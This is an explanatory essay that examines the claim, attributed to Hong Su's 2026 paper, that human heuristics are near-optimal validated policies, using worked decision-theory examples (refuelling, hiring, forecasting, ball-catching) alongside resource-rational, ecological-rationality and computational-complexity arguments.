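# Human heuristics as validated rational policies, and what written descriptions of them leave out

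## The argument and the concepts it uses

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information or skips some of the computation. For example, a driver might fill the tank whenever the warning light comes on, without considering tomorrow's mileage or prices at other stations. People rely on such rules most when a problem is too large to solve outright. In MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems*, the neuroscientist Mehrdad Jazayeri gives the example of a maze, which people break into parts and solve using a simple procedure for each.

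Whether it is rational to live by heuristics is an old question in epistemology and decision theory. One answer is that people have acted on their rules of thumb, seen the results and corrected the rules for a very long time, so the rules they now hold have a record of success. Some AI research further concludes that an artificial agent given human rules of thumb receives strategies that have already passed a test.

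The computer scientist Hong Su (2026) states the argument compactly in *Human Simulation Computation*. Su proposes an AI system that uses a language model and human thinking strategies to think, act, reflect and learn in a continuous loop. The strategies are general habits of thought. The system should attend to whatever differs from the normal course of events, look for more information when its view is too narrow, consider the opposite of a proposal, and plan several actions before choosing one. Su also gives a formula for attending to differences, in which the system keeps only the candidate actions whose deviation from the expected state exceeds a threshold and never examines the others. This strategy is a heuristic in the strict sense, because it saves work but Su offers no guarantee that it keeps the best candidate.

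Why trust such habits? Su's answer is that long interaction with real environments shaped, validated and refined them, and that they have repeatedly served survival, adaptation and the pursuit of goals. Equation 10 of the paper puts this in the language of decision theory. With its sum written out term by term, and with *J* for the quantity to be maximised, it reads:

$$\pi_h \approx \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[u_0 + \gamma u_1 + \gamma^2 u_2 + \dots + \gamma^T u_T\right]$$

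A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, and π_h is the human-inspired thinking policy. At each time step *t*, the environment's feedback yields a utility signal u_t, a number for how well things are going. Su describes the goal as "living better", with safety, stable resources and satisfied goals as examples. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, reduces the weight of later utility, and *T* is the last step that counts. 𝔼 marks an average over all the possible outcomes if the agent follows π. "Arg max" picks out the policy with the highest average, so the equation means that human thinking is approximately the best policy.

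Su then argues that written material encodes descriptions of the strategies but lacks the feedback loops that validated them. A system that has the strategies built in, and keeps testing them through its own actions, "inherits not only symbolic rationality but also empirically grounded rational behavior".

### Policies, rewards and value

Suppose the driver's tank is either high or low each morning. These are the two states. When the tank is high, the driver just drives, and the tank is low the next morning with probability 0.25. When it is low, the driver can either refuel or drive on. Refuelling takes time, which counts as a reward of −1, and the tank is high the next morning. Driving on has a reward of 0 unless the car runs dry, which happens with probability 0.04. In that case the reward is −20 and the rescue service fills the tank. Otherwise the tank stays low.

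This is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Richard Bellman's work of 1957. It is the standard model of a sequential decision problem, in which each action changes later situations, so the agent has to judge actions by their long-run results. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects the future. In the example, the risk of running dry depends on how full the tank is this morning, regardless of what happened last week. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives a similar example in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where a robot that collects empty cans decides from its battery level whether to search, wait or recharge, and loses three points each time it has to be rescued.

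The value of a policy, which Su writes as *J*, is the total reward an agent can expect from following it in a given environment. Most authors discount this total, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ to the power *t*. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

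Take γ as 0.9 for the driver, and let V_H and V_L be the values of starting with a high or a low tank. For the policy "refuel whenever the tank is low" they satisfy two equations:

$$V_H = 0.9\,(0.75\,V_H + 0.25\,V_L), \qquad V_L = -1 + 0.9\,V_H$$

The solution is about −1.84 for a high tank and −2.65 for a low one. For the policy "always drive on", the second equation becomes

$$V_L = 0.04\,(-20 + 0.9\,V_H) + 0.96\,(0.9\,V_L)$$

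and the values fall to about −4.99 and −7.20. Yet on any single morning driving on looks like the better choice, since it costs 0.8 on average (0.04 times 20) and refuelling costs 1. The advantage of refuelling lies in the safe mornings that follow. Starting from a high tank, the value gap, meaning the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy in use, is 3.15 for the driver who never stops for fuel. How much the driver cares about the future also matters: once γ drops below about 0.22, driving on becomes the best policy.

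If the fuel gauge breaks, the driver can no longer see the state and has only clues, such as the number of days since the last fill. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a generalisation that *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* traces to Karl Johan Åström in 1965. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought planning techniques for POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence. A policy must now specify an action for each full history of observations or for each belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. One day after a high tank, the driver should put the chance of a low tank at 25 per cent, and after two days without a breakdown, at 43 per cent. The sums are easy in a problem this small, but Murphy's survey describes computing the belief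 and the best policy in general as "wildly intractable". A heuristic such as "fill up every third day" avoids the calculation.

### What equation 10 leaves open

The framework is broad enough for Su's purpose. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that an action can be a choice of what to think about, so a habit of thought can count as a policy, just as a driving rule can. But the driver's value gap could be computed only because the example specified the states, probabilities, rewards and discount. Su does not specify any of these for human life, say which rival policies the maximum covers, or give a measure of how close "approximately" has to be.

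The claim that introduces the equation, that human strategies "implicitly seek to maximize expected utility", is also weaker than the equation, because people can seek a maximum for generations and remain far from it.

Su's argument gets from seeking to succeeding only if feedback improves the strategies, which the paper assumes. Equation 7 assumes that learning reduces the expected distance between what the agent predicts and what it then observes. Even if it does, better prediction doesn't necessarily raise utility, since a driver can foresee exactly when the car will run out of fuel and still not stop to refuel.

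Another difficulty is that the standard of success can change. Sutton and Barto's chapter places the calculation of rewards outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Su lets the agent's own thinking reinterpret rewards, so a pleasure that damages the agent in the long run can become a penalty. People do revise their goals this way, and Su's comparison with smoking and drinking is fair. But success under one set of goals is weak evidence of success under another, and "survival, adaptation, and goal satisfaction" may already conflict with one another.

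Su, who submitted the paper on 20 January 2026, argues entirely from theory. The section containing equation 10 is titled "Proof", but Su introduces it as a brief theoretical justification. In the conclusion, Su leaves implementation and convergence analysis to future work. Su asks whether human heuristics are validated rational policies but does not settle the question.

The follow-up papers build parts of the system. In *Human-Inspired Continuous Learning of Internal Reasoning Processes*, Su (2026) had a language model work out when a simulated temperature sensor had failed, with 20 runs for each method. Access to logs of earlier runs cut the average time from 32.42 seconds to 26.16. This is a reduction of 19 per cent; Su reports 23.9 per cent because he divides the difference by the shorter time. In April, *Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, 2026) set out the design of a scheduler that learns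 from the system's logs when to plan, criticise or recall. In October, *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Su, 2026) described a small network trained to suggest which relation among a robot's signals deserved attention. Its suggestions raised a language model's score for identifying the relevant factors from 0.789 to 0.868, where 1 is perfect. These experiments test whether a system can benefit from its own past experience, but none compares a strategy that people use with the best available policy.

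### How a language model learns

Su's point about text depends on describing language models as "fundamentally trained on static language corpora". That description fits the first stage of their development, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents this process for six open models. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. A middle stage continued the same training on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, including records of agents at work.

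The next stage of training uses reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. The K2-Horizon team placed copies of the model in environments such as a software sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scored each outcome, and training shifted the model towards the behaviour that had succeeded. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes this stage in the same terms as the mathematics above. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is 1 or 0 according to an automatic check, minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The language model is itself a policy in an MDP, and its developers push it towards higher expected reward, much as life is assumed to push people in equation 10.

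This addition is common. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as the method of choice for eliciting reasoning from language models. The method is also used beyond text problems. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) uses it to train an existing model with 4 billion parameters to control simulated robots by writing code. The model practised on 45 task instances, in rounds of 128 attempts, with no demonstrations to copy.

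So the claim that models learn only from static text is true only of pretraining. A narrower claim still holds, that the feedback models receive comes from tasks with a ready score. The largest K2-Horizon model spent 4.7 days training on this feedback, while people formed their strategies over far longer periods, in environments where nobody had written a verifier. If Su is right, models still lack feedback from such environments.

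Silver and Sutton also look beyond human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), but they expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning predominantly from experience, which leaves inherited human strategies a smaller role than Su gives them.

### Four claims

Su's argument contains four claims, and each can be false while others are true.

1. Human strategies are near-optimal: their value is close to that of the best policy.
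2. Feedback validated them: outcomes gave people evidence that these strategies achieve a stated goal, in a stated environment, better than stated alternatives.
3. Text loses something that an agent needs in order to use them well.
4. An agent that receives the strategies inherits their validation.

A rule can be near-optimal without having been validated. A driver may refuel at a quarter of a tank because her father did, and the rule could be close to the best one even though she has never compared it with anything. Her neighbour has tried two rules over many years and kept the better one. That is a kind of validation, but a rule he never thought of might be better than both. Whether a rule counts as near-optimal also depends on whether one subtracts the effort of thinking from its benefits, as in resource rationality, or measures how well it fits a particular kind of environment, as in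 ecological rationality.

If the neighbour writes down "fill up when it gets low", he leaves out how low the gauge can get on his car, which he knows from experience. Now suppose someone copies his rule, in full detail, into the instructions of an agent that manages electric vans. Charging takes much longer than filling a tank, and stations may be further apart, so the rule's good record with a petrol car doesn't show that it will work for the vans.

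Claims 3 and 4 are in tension in Su's design. Su wants to give the language model human thinking modes as structured inputs, which in practice means text. If text leaves out what made the strategies work, so do these inputs. Su's remedy is to have the agent test the strategies in its environment and update them. This may well succeed, but then the evidence that a strategy works for the agent comes from the agent's own trials, and the human record provides only the strategies it starts with.

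The answer matters to people who build agents because many of them already supply strategies as agent skills, which are packages of written instructions that an agent can read while it works. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) describes skills that were written with Anthropic's model Claude, tried on 21 other models and revised after recurring failures. If a strategy's validation carried over to its written description, builders could skip much of that testing. If it does not, even a strategy that people have used successfully for a long time still needs a trial with each new model and task.

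## What it means for a heuristic to be approximately optimal

In equation 10, Su places human thinking close to the best policy. A strategy can be close in at least three senses. It can produce the same actions as the best policy. It can produce different actions and still have a small value gap. Or it can be the best strategy available to an agent with limited time, memory and computing power, even if an agent without those limits would do far better.

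Choosing the same actions most of the time does not guarantee a small value gap. The driver who refuels whenever her tank is low finds it high on 80 per cent of mornings, and on those mornings a driver who never refuels would do the same as she does. The whole value gap of 3.15 between them comes from the other 20 per cent. The rate of agreement also depends on which driver's mornings are counted, because the driver who never refuels has a low tank on about 86 per cent of hers.

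### Ten candidates for one job

Different actions can also have nearly equal value, as in the secretary problem. An employer interviews ten candidates in random order. After each interview she knows only how that person ranks among those she has seen, and she must hire or reject them on the spot. She succeeds only if she hires the best of the ten. Her best policy is to reject a fixed number of candidates and then hire the first one who is better than everyone before them. If nobody is, she hires the tenth.

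Suppose she skips *r* candidates. The best of the ten has a 1 in 10 chance of being in any given position *k*. She gets as far as that position only if the strongest of the *k* − 1 earlier candidates was among the *r* she skipped, which has probability *r*/(*k* − 1). Adding up the positions after the skipped ones gives her chance of success:

$$P(r) = \frac{r}{10}\left(\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{9}\right)$$

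| Candidates skipped | Chance of hiring the best | Average number of interviews | Average quality of the hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.283 | 3.8 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 5.7 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 7.0 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 8.0 | 0.700 |

Skipping the first three candidates is best, but skipping four lowers the chance of hiring the best of the ten by only 0.0004. The two rules lead to different hires in a quarter of all searches, whenever the fourth candidate is the best so far. An employer who hires that candidate has a 0.4 chance of getting the best of the ten, and one who moves on has a 0.398 chance. The two employers would therefore often act differently, with almost no effect on their chances of success.

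Skipping only one candidate looks much worse, with about 71 per cent of the best rule's chance of hiring the top candidate. But how it compares depends on the goal. In the last column of the table, each candidate's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, and a good hire is worth having even if someone better was available. Under these assumptions, skipping two is best, and skipping one does exactly as well as skipping four.

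### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Interviews also take time. If each one reduces the payoff by 5 per cent of the best candidate's value, and only the best candidate counts, skipping three candidates leaves a net value of 0.049. The crude rule of skipping one leaves 0.091, which is now the highest in the table.

Resource rationality applies this kind of accounting to thought. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the resource-rational heuristic *h*\* for a brain *B* in an environment *E* as

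$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)\big]\Big)$$

H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain can run, and *u* measures how good the result is for the person. Running a heuristic takes time t_h and uses mental resources ρ, such as attention or working memory. λ stands for what the person could have gained by using those resources elsewhere. Both averages depend on the environment and on what the person observes and already believes.

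Older economic models of search account for the resources needed to gather information, such as by visiting shops to learn their prices. Lieder and Griffiths's definition also accounts for the mental effort of using that information. Imagining how useful each product would be in every possible situation takes much more effort than comparing prices.

Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved the formula for most everyday decisions, so people don't have to solve it in their heads. This is close to Su's view. But because experience gives only limited information about the environment, they replace the true environment in the formula with what a person's own and inherited experience has revealed about it. They add that adaptation has limits too, so people's heuristics are unlikely to be perfectly resource-rational. They consider it "too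 early to know how resource-rational people really are", and in their reply to critics they describe optimality as an assumption that helps researchers generate hypotheses about the mind. Su therefore cannot cite them as having shown that human strategies are near-optimal.

### Choosing what to think about next

A person who is thinking must repeatedly decide whether to think further and about what. Suppose she may pick one of many bets, each with a fixed payoff between 0 and 25 cents, all amounts equally likely. Reading a payoff takes effort worth 1 cent. If the best payoff she has found is *x* cents, reading one more improves it by (25 − *x*)²/50 cents on average. The expected improvement is 4.5 cents if her best payoff is 10 cents, so she should read on. It is half a cent if her best is 20 cents, so she should stop. The break-even point is 17.9 cents.

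Her best policy is therefore to take the first bet that pays about 18 cents or more. In the mid-1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described this kind of rule, which chooses the first option that is good enough, and named it satisficing. He argued that a rational strategy must fit both the environment and the limits of the mind. Satisficing is exactly optimal in this example because reading has a price, but it would be a poor rule if reading were free.

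In the late 1980s and the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers including Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell turned the idea into a theory for machines. In 1995, Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a program as bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. The definition applies to the program as a whole, so a program that makes some bad decisions quickly can beat one that makes each decision well but too late. The standard is attainable because it compares only programs that the machine can run. In *Beyond bounded rationality*, Lieder (2018) acknowledges this work as fundamental to his own, which applied the standard to people.

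Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* treats thinking as a meta-level Markov decision process. The state is what the agent currently believes, and an action is either one more computation or a decision to stop and choose. Each computation has a cost, and stopping brings the payoff of the chosen option. A learning algorithm can then search for good ways of thinking. In gambles where the payoff depends on the colour of a ball, the algorithm rediscovered several known heuristics and found a new one. The new heuristic checks only the payoffs for the most likely colour and accepts the first bet whose payoff reaches a set level. In an environment much like the example above, where processing a payoff costs 1 cent and the highest payoff is 25 cents, that level is about 16 cents.

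Often the agent has only clues about how much each option is worth to her. *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Chang and Howes, 2021) therefore models choice as a partially observable process. The model learns which information to gather, whether to calculate an option's value or compare two options directly, and when to choose. The other options on offer can influence what people choose, which many researchers took as a sign of irrationality. The model makes similar choices because the context helps it infer which option is best.

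Choosing the best thing to think about also takes thought, so this approach could lead to an infinite regress. Lieder and Griffiths concede that making this choice optimally is even harder to compute than making the original decision optimally. They expect a resource-rational person to sometimes decide too hastily and sometimes think too long, and they judge her way of thinking by its average result across the environment she is adapted to. A single foolish decision or a few clever ones are therefore not evidence for or against resource rationality.

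### When there is no optimum to compute

All these examples have a best policy because their possible states and probabilities are known. People rarely have this information in real life. An employer may not know how many people will apply, whether the strongest tend to apply early, or whether the job will still exist next year. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd, Henry Brighton and other defenders of ecological rationality consider such uncertainty normal. They judge how rational a heuristic is by how well it succeeds in a particular kind of environment, not by how close it comes to a calculated optimum.

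Fu and Sridharan (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* that maximising expected utility suits problems of risk, where the decision-maker knows the possible states and outcomes. Under what they call open-world uncertainty, she does not know them, the optimal solution is ill-defined, and estimated probabilities may be meaningless. One commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article gives everyday examples. Someone deciding whom to marry, which job to take or what house to buy cannot write down probability distributions she trusts.

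If this is right, equation 10 fails at the "arg max", because there is no best policy for human thinking to approximate. A critic can answer that the world has a best policy even if nobody can identify it. That would not make the equation easier to support, because nobody could measure how far people are from an unidentified policy.

Ecological rationality also has a positive argument, that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate. It rests on a standard result in statistics. If someone uses a rule to make predictions from a sample of past cases, the expected squared error has three parts:

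$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is how far off the rule's predictions would be on average over many samples. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is unpredictable variation that no rule can remove.

Suppose a commuter wants to predict how long Friday's journey will take. Journeys on the same weekday vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and Friday journeys take 4 minutes longer than the average for the week. After four weeks, she can average her four Friday journeys, which gives no bias and a variance of 100/4 = 25. Or she can average all 20 journeys, which gives a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 100/20 = 5, for a total of 21. The random variation in the journey she is predicting adds the same amount to both errors, so the average of all 20 journeys predicts better. The two methods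 tie after five weeks, and after ten weeks the Friday average has the lower error, 10 against 18.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues use this reasoning to explain the success of very simple rules. Tallying means counting the reasons for each option without weighting them, and take-the-best means choosing by only the most useful clue that distinguishes the options. Both rules leave out relevant information, but they also require fewer estimates from a small sample.

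The commuter could do better still if she knew how much journeys vary and that weekdays typically differ from the average by about 4 minutes. She could then start from the overall average and move 44 per cent of the way towards the Friday average, which would cut the error to 13.9. Defenders of optimisation regard the heuristic as a rough version of this calculation. Defenders of ecological rationality reply that people in an unfamiliar environment lack the knowledge it requires. So part of the dispute is over how much people know about their environment before they start to learn.

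Fu and Sridharan offer their own system as evidence that simple heuristics work in practice. The system interprets ambiguous requests in a simulated home, such as "place a fruit on the table" when there are several kinds of fruit, and it did better than language-model baselines. But it combines heuristics with logical reasoning and a learned hierarchy of concepts, so we can't tell from its success how much ignoring information contributed.

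The bias-variance argument also fits poorly with Su's appeal to long experience. Ignoring information helps most when experience is short, and in a stable environment the advantage shrinks as evidence accumulates. A heuristic that was right for the commuter's first month is a mistake by her third. But if roadworks change her route every few weeks, she never gathers enough data on Fridays, and the heuristic remains the better choice.

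### Optimal for which goal, and within which limits?

Suppose a researcher watches a driver who never refuels and concludes that her policy is optimal, because what she wants is to keep driving. The explanation is absurd, but it fits everything she does. For any policy π, one can define a reward that pays 1 whenever the agent does what π prescribes and 0 otherwise:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

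Under this reward, π is the best policy. A reward of zero for everything is even simpler, and it makes every policy optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell ran into this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they tried to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Many rewards could make the same behaviour optimal, so they had to add their own rules to choose among them.

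Ng and Russell assumed that the agent they observed behaved optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns her reward into a policy and includes all her biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The driver who never refuels may want to drive on and choose well, want nothing and act from habit, or hate driving on and reliably choose the worst action. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so observing her further can't show which is correct.

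A preference for simple explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that absurd accounts of this kind are among the simplest, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour itself. A reasonable account of someone's goals and biases needs a longer program. They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about what people value or how they reason, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

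For Su, this means that "living better" must be defined independently of what people do. If *J* stands for whatever people pursue, equation 10 is true of every possible way of life. If *J* stands for years of healthy life, or income after ten years, the equation can be tested and may be false.

Resource rationality adds limits and costs, which a researcher could also adjust until the behaviour looks optimal. In the hiring problem, skipping one candidate beats the other rules if an interview costs between about 4.5 and 6.5 per cent of the prize. A researcher who sees an employer skip one candidate can always claim that the employer's interviews cost 5 per cent of the prize. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raise this worry in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They note that researchers use decision time as the limit in one field, memory in another and communication effort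 in a third, and warn that without restrictions on what counts as a limit, resource-rational explanations may become "just-so" stories. They would prefer to use one kind of limit throughout, the amount of information a mental process can carry.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that minds do have different kinds of limits, and that researchers must ground each one in evidence or test it. This is the right requirement, but they agree that no principled method for meeting it exists yet. They also suggest inferring people's limits by assuming that people are optimal. This is a reasonable way to study limits, but the result cannot then serve as evidence that people are optimal.

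Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely hard in practice to explain biases as the best use of limited thought in some ancestral environment. They also firmly reject an assumption this explanation would need, that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### A test with the goal and the costs held fixed

A fair test would set the goal in advance and keep the penalty for mental effort the same while changing the environment. *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games* (Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2023) came close to this with 600 online participants. Each played 50 different games, each against a randomly chosen person. Both players picked one of three options, and the two choices together determined their payoffs, whole numbers from 0 to 9. In half of the groups, outcomes good for one player were usually good for the other, while in the rest, one player's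 gain was usually the other's loss.

In the environment where interests are shared, a player does well with the shortcut of looking for an outcome that is good for both players, while in the one where interests conflict, it is safer to choose the option with the highest guaranteed payoff. Working out what the other player will do could be more accurate than either shortcut, but it takes more effort.

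Four of the 50 games were the same for everyone. In one of them, a player could aim for an outcome worth 8 to each side and risk getting nothing, or take a guaranteed 5. The two groups behaved differently in the shared games, as the researchers had predicted before the experiment. If people had analysed each game afresh, their earlier games should have made no difference.

The researchers then built a model in which people use the heuristics with the highest payoff after subtracting a penalty for mental effort. They estimated one set of penalties from both environments together and calculated the best heuristics for each environment. The model predicted the most common choice 88 per cent of the time in games held out from fitting. A version with separate settings for each environment did no better on this measure, and a standard model of strategic reasoning reached 80 per cent.

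This is good evidence against the charge that resource rationality can explain any behaviour. Because the costs were the same in both environments, the researchers could not explain a change in behaviour by inventing a new cost. They still had some freedom, because they chose which heuristics to include in the model and estimated the costs from people's choices instead of measuring effort separately. They also assumed that participants cared about the payoffs in the games, which is a safer assumption in a laboratory than in the rest of life.

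The 88 per cent is a rate of correct predictions, so it does not mean that people earned 88 per cent of what was possible. A heuristic can also be resource-rational and still fail badly in a new situation. Callaway and colleagues imagine Lucy, who has played only games in which players do well by cooperating. Her habit of looking for the outcome that is best for both players is well adapted to those games. In a game where each player gains by betraying the other, it leads her to pick an option that is worse for her whatever the other player does. The success of human strategies in planning and gambling likewise depends on the environment in which researchers test them.

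### How hard it is to find a good strategy

Even if everyone agreed on the goal, the costs and the environment, the best policy might take too long to find. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

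An approximate answer may be no easier to get than an exact one. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies a person who must choose an action after receiving a signal about the state of the world. The person knows the process that produces the signal but isn't told how likely each signal is in each state. An investor reading a company's accounts is in this position. Liu shows that choosing the best action after every signal is intractable, even with only two possible signals, unless one action is best in every state.

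Suppose that taking an umbrella is worth 8 in rain and 9 in dry weather, and that leaving it at home is worth 2 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Someone who always takes an umbrella gets all of the available value in rain and 90 per cent of it in dry weather, so she is sure of at least 90 per cent without looking at a forecast. By Liu's second theorem, no tractable method can guarantee more than 90 per cent after every possible forecast from every possible forecasting process, so her heuristic gives the best feasible guarantee even though it ignores the forecast.

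Even if a person only needs good results on average, rather than after every signal, the problem is still hard when the number of possible signals can be enormous. If the number is manageable, she can simulate the process many times and learn which action tends to work. With high confidence, this gets her as close as she likes to the best average result, though not exactly to it. So near-optimal choice is feasible where the same few signals keep recurring, which is also where people have the best chance of learning from experience.

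Resource rationality requires only the best strategy that the agent can run, which seems to avoid these problems, but that strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. Patricia Rich, Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that adapting a whole set of heuristics to an environment can itself be intractable. Evolution and learning also have to search for good heuristics, so they face the same difficulty.

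All these results rest on unproved assumptions about classes of problems:

| Problem | Intractable if |
|---|---|
| Best policy for a POMDP over a limited number of steps | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Best action after every signal (Liu) | P ≠ PP |
| A better guarantee after every signal than a fixed action gives (Liu) | P ≠ NP |
| A better average result than a fixed action gives, with unlimited signals (Liu) | BPP ≠ SZK |
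| A well-adapted set of heuristics (Rich, van Rooij and colleagues) | P ≠ NP |

P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs satisfy a logical formula. BPP is the version of P that allows random choices and a small chance of error. SZK includes the problem of telling whether two random processes produce similar or very different results. The assumptions about PP and PSPACE follow from P ≠ NP because both classes contain NP, but the assumption about SZK is separate.

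None of the five results in the table requires the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. A method that solved 3-SAT in less than exponential time would refute the hypothesis, but it would prove that P = NP only if it ran in polynomial time. If it were slower than that, the five results would stand, but the hypothesis could no longer support a claim that finding good heuristics must take exponential time.

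The results also concern the worst case, so they rule out a method that succeeds in every environment, but a particular environment may still be easy. People could have found excellent strategies for the situations they meet most often. However, the results undermine the inference that a long period of adaptation leads to a nearly optimal strategy, because a search can improve at every step for a very long time and still end far from the best one.

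## Human strategies compared with better solutions

To find out how close people have come to the best strategies, researchers need a task with a clear goal, a record of what people do, and a better strategy to compare it with, such as a calculated optimum, a carefully tuned rule or a program that outplays everyone. Such tests exist for only a small, odd collection of activities. In some, people behave much like an ideal decision-maker, but in one they spend about ten times as much as they need to.

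### Running to catch a ball

An outfielder in baseball has about three seconds to reach the place where a high ball will land. Gigerenzer and Brighton think she follows a heuristic, watching the ball and adjusting her speed to control the angle at which she looks up. They object to the theory that she predicts the landing point and runs there, because she would have to allow for wind, spin and air resistance.

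The physicist Seville Chapman worked out in 1968 why this can succeed. Without air resistance, a ball that stays in the air for *T* seconds is at height ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) after *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the fielder runs straight towards the ball at a constant speed that gets her to the landing point exactly on time. The horizontal distance between them then shrinks steadily to zero, so it equals *c*(*T* − *t*), where *c* is the speed at which they approach each other. The tangent of her viewing angle α is the height divided by the distance:

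$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t\,(T-t)}{c\,(T-t)} = \frac{g\,t}{2c}$$

The landing time cancels out, and the tangent grows at a constant rate. If its growth speeds up, the ball is going over her head and she should back up. If its growth slows, the ball will fall short and she should run in. She can make these corrections without knowing where or when the ball will land.

For balls hit to one side, Chapman proposed a second rule, that the fielder keep her bearing to the ball constant. Later researchers suggested two more, that she speed up whenever the ball drifts from the centre of her view, or that she run so that the ball seems to travel along a straight line.

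Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, asked what an ideal catcher would do. They modelled the task as a POMDP whose state consists of the position and velocity of the ball, those of the catcher, and the direction of her gaze. At each step she chooses how hard to push off, in which direction, and how to turn her gaze. She sees the ball less precisely when it is far away or off to one side, and she runs more slowly backwards than forwards. Her strength and top speed come from data on Usain Bolt's record sprint. She tries to minimise a cost *C* with four parts:

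$$C = \underbrace{w_0\lVert\mu_b-\mu_c\rVert^2}_{\text{final distance}} + \underbrace{w_1\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_N}_{\text{final uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\tau w_2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_k}_{\text{uncertainty on the way}} + \underbrace{\tau\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}u_k^{\top}Mu_k}_{\text{energy}}$$

Here μ_b and μ_c are where she expects the ball and herself to be at the end. The trace, tr Σ_k, adds up the variances in her belief at step *k*. Her action at that step is u_k, each step lasts τ seconds, and the weights w_0, w_1, w_2 and *M* set how much each part counts. At every step she plans the rest of the run, assuming she will see what she expects. She then takes the first action, looks again and replans.

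The researchers recreated an earlier experiment with human catchers, in which the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point. They had not programmed any of the four heuristics into the model, but the simulated catcher's movements fitted all four about as closely as people's had. The fit held when they doubled the distances. Watching the ball keeps the catcher's uncertainty low, and a forecast several seconds ahead is little better than a guess when the ball's flight is hard to predict.

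The heuristics fail when the ball is too fast for the simulated catcher to reach by running backwards or sideways. She then turns away from it, sprints, and looks back when she is close to the landing point. Her movements during such a run fit none of the four rules, even in the last moments when she is watching the ball again. She has to rely on a prediction, as the best outfielders apparently do when they turn their backs on the ball.

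Reviewers of *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016) raised several doubts. Replanning in this way only approximates the optimum. The researchers added the penalty for uncertainty along the way by hand, and one reviewer thought the penalty itself looked like a heuristic. Another suggested that a slightly richer rule, such as "turn and run if the angle changes too quickly", might handle the fast balls without prediction. The study also collected no new data from people, and its result depends on an assumed cost function. It gives a good reason why the fielder's heuristics could be nearly optimal while she can watch the ball, but it does not measure how many catches real fielders lose by using them.

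### Foraging, planning and gambling in the laboratory

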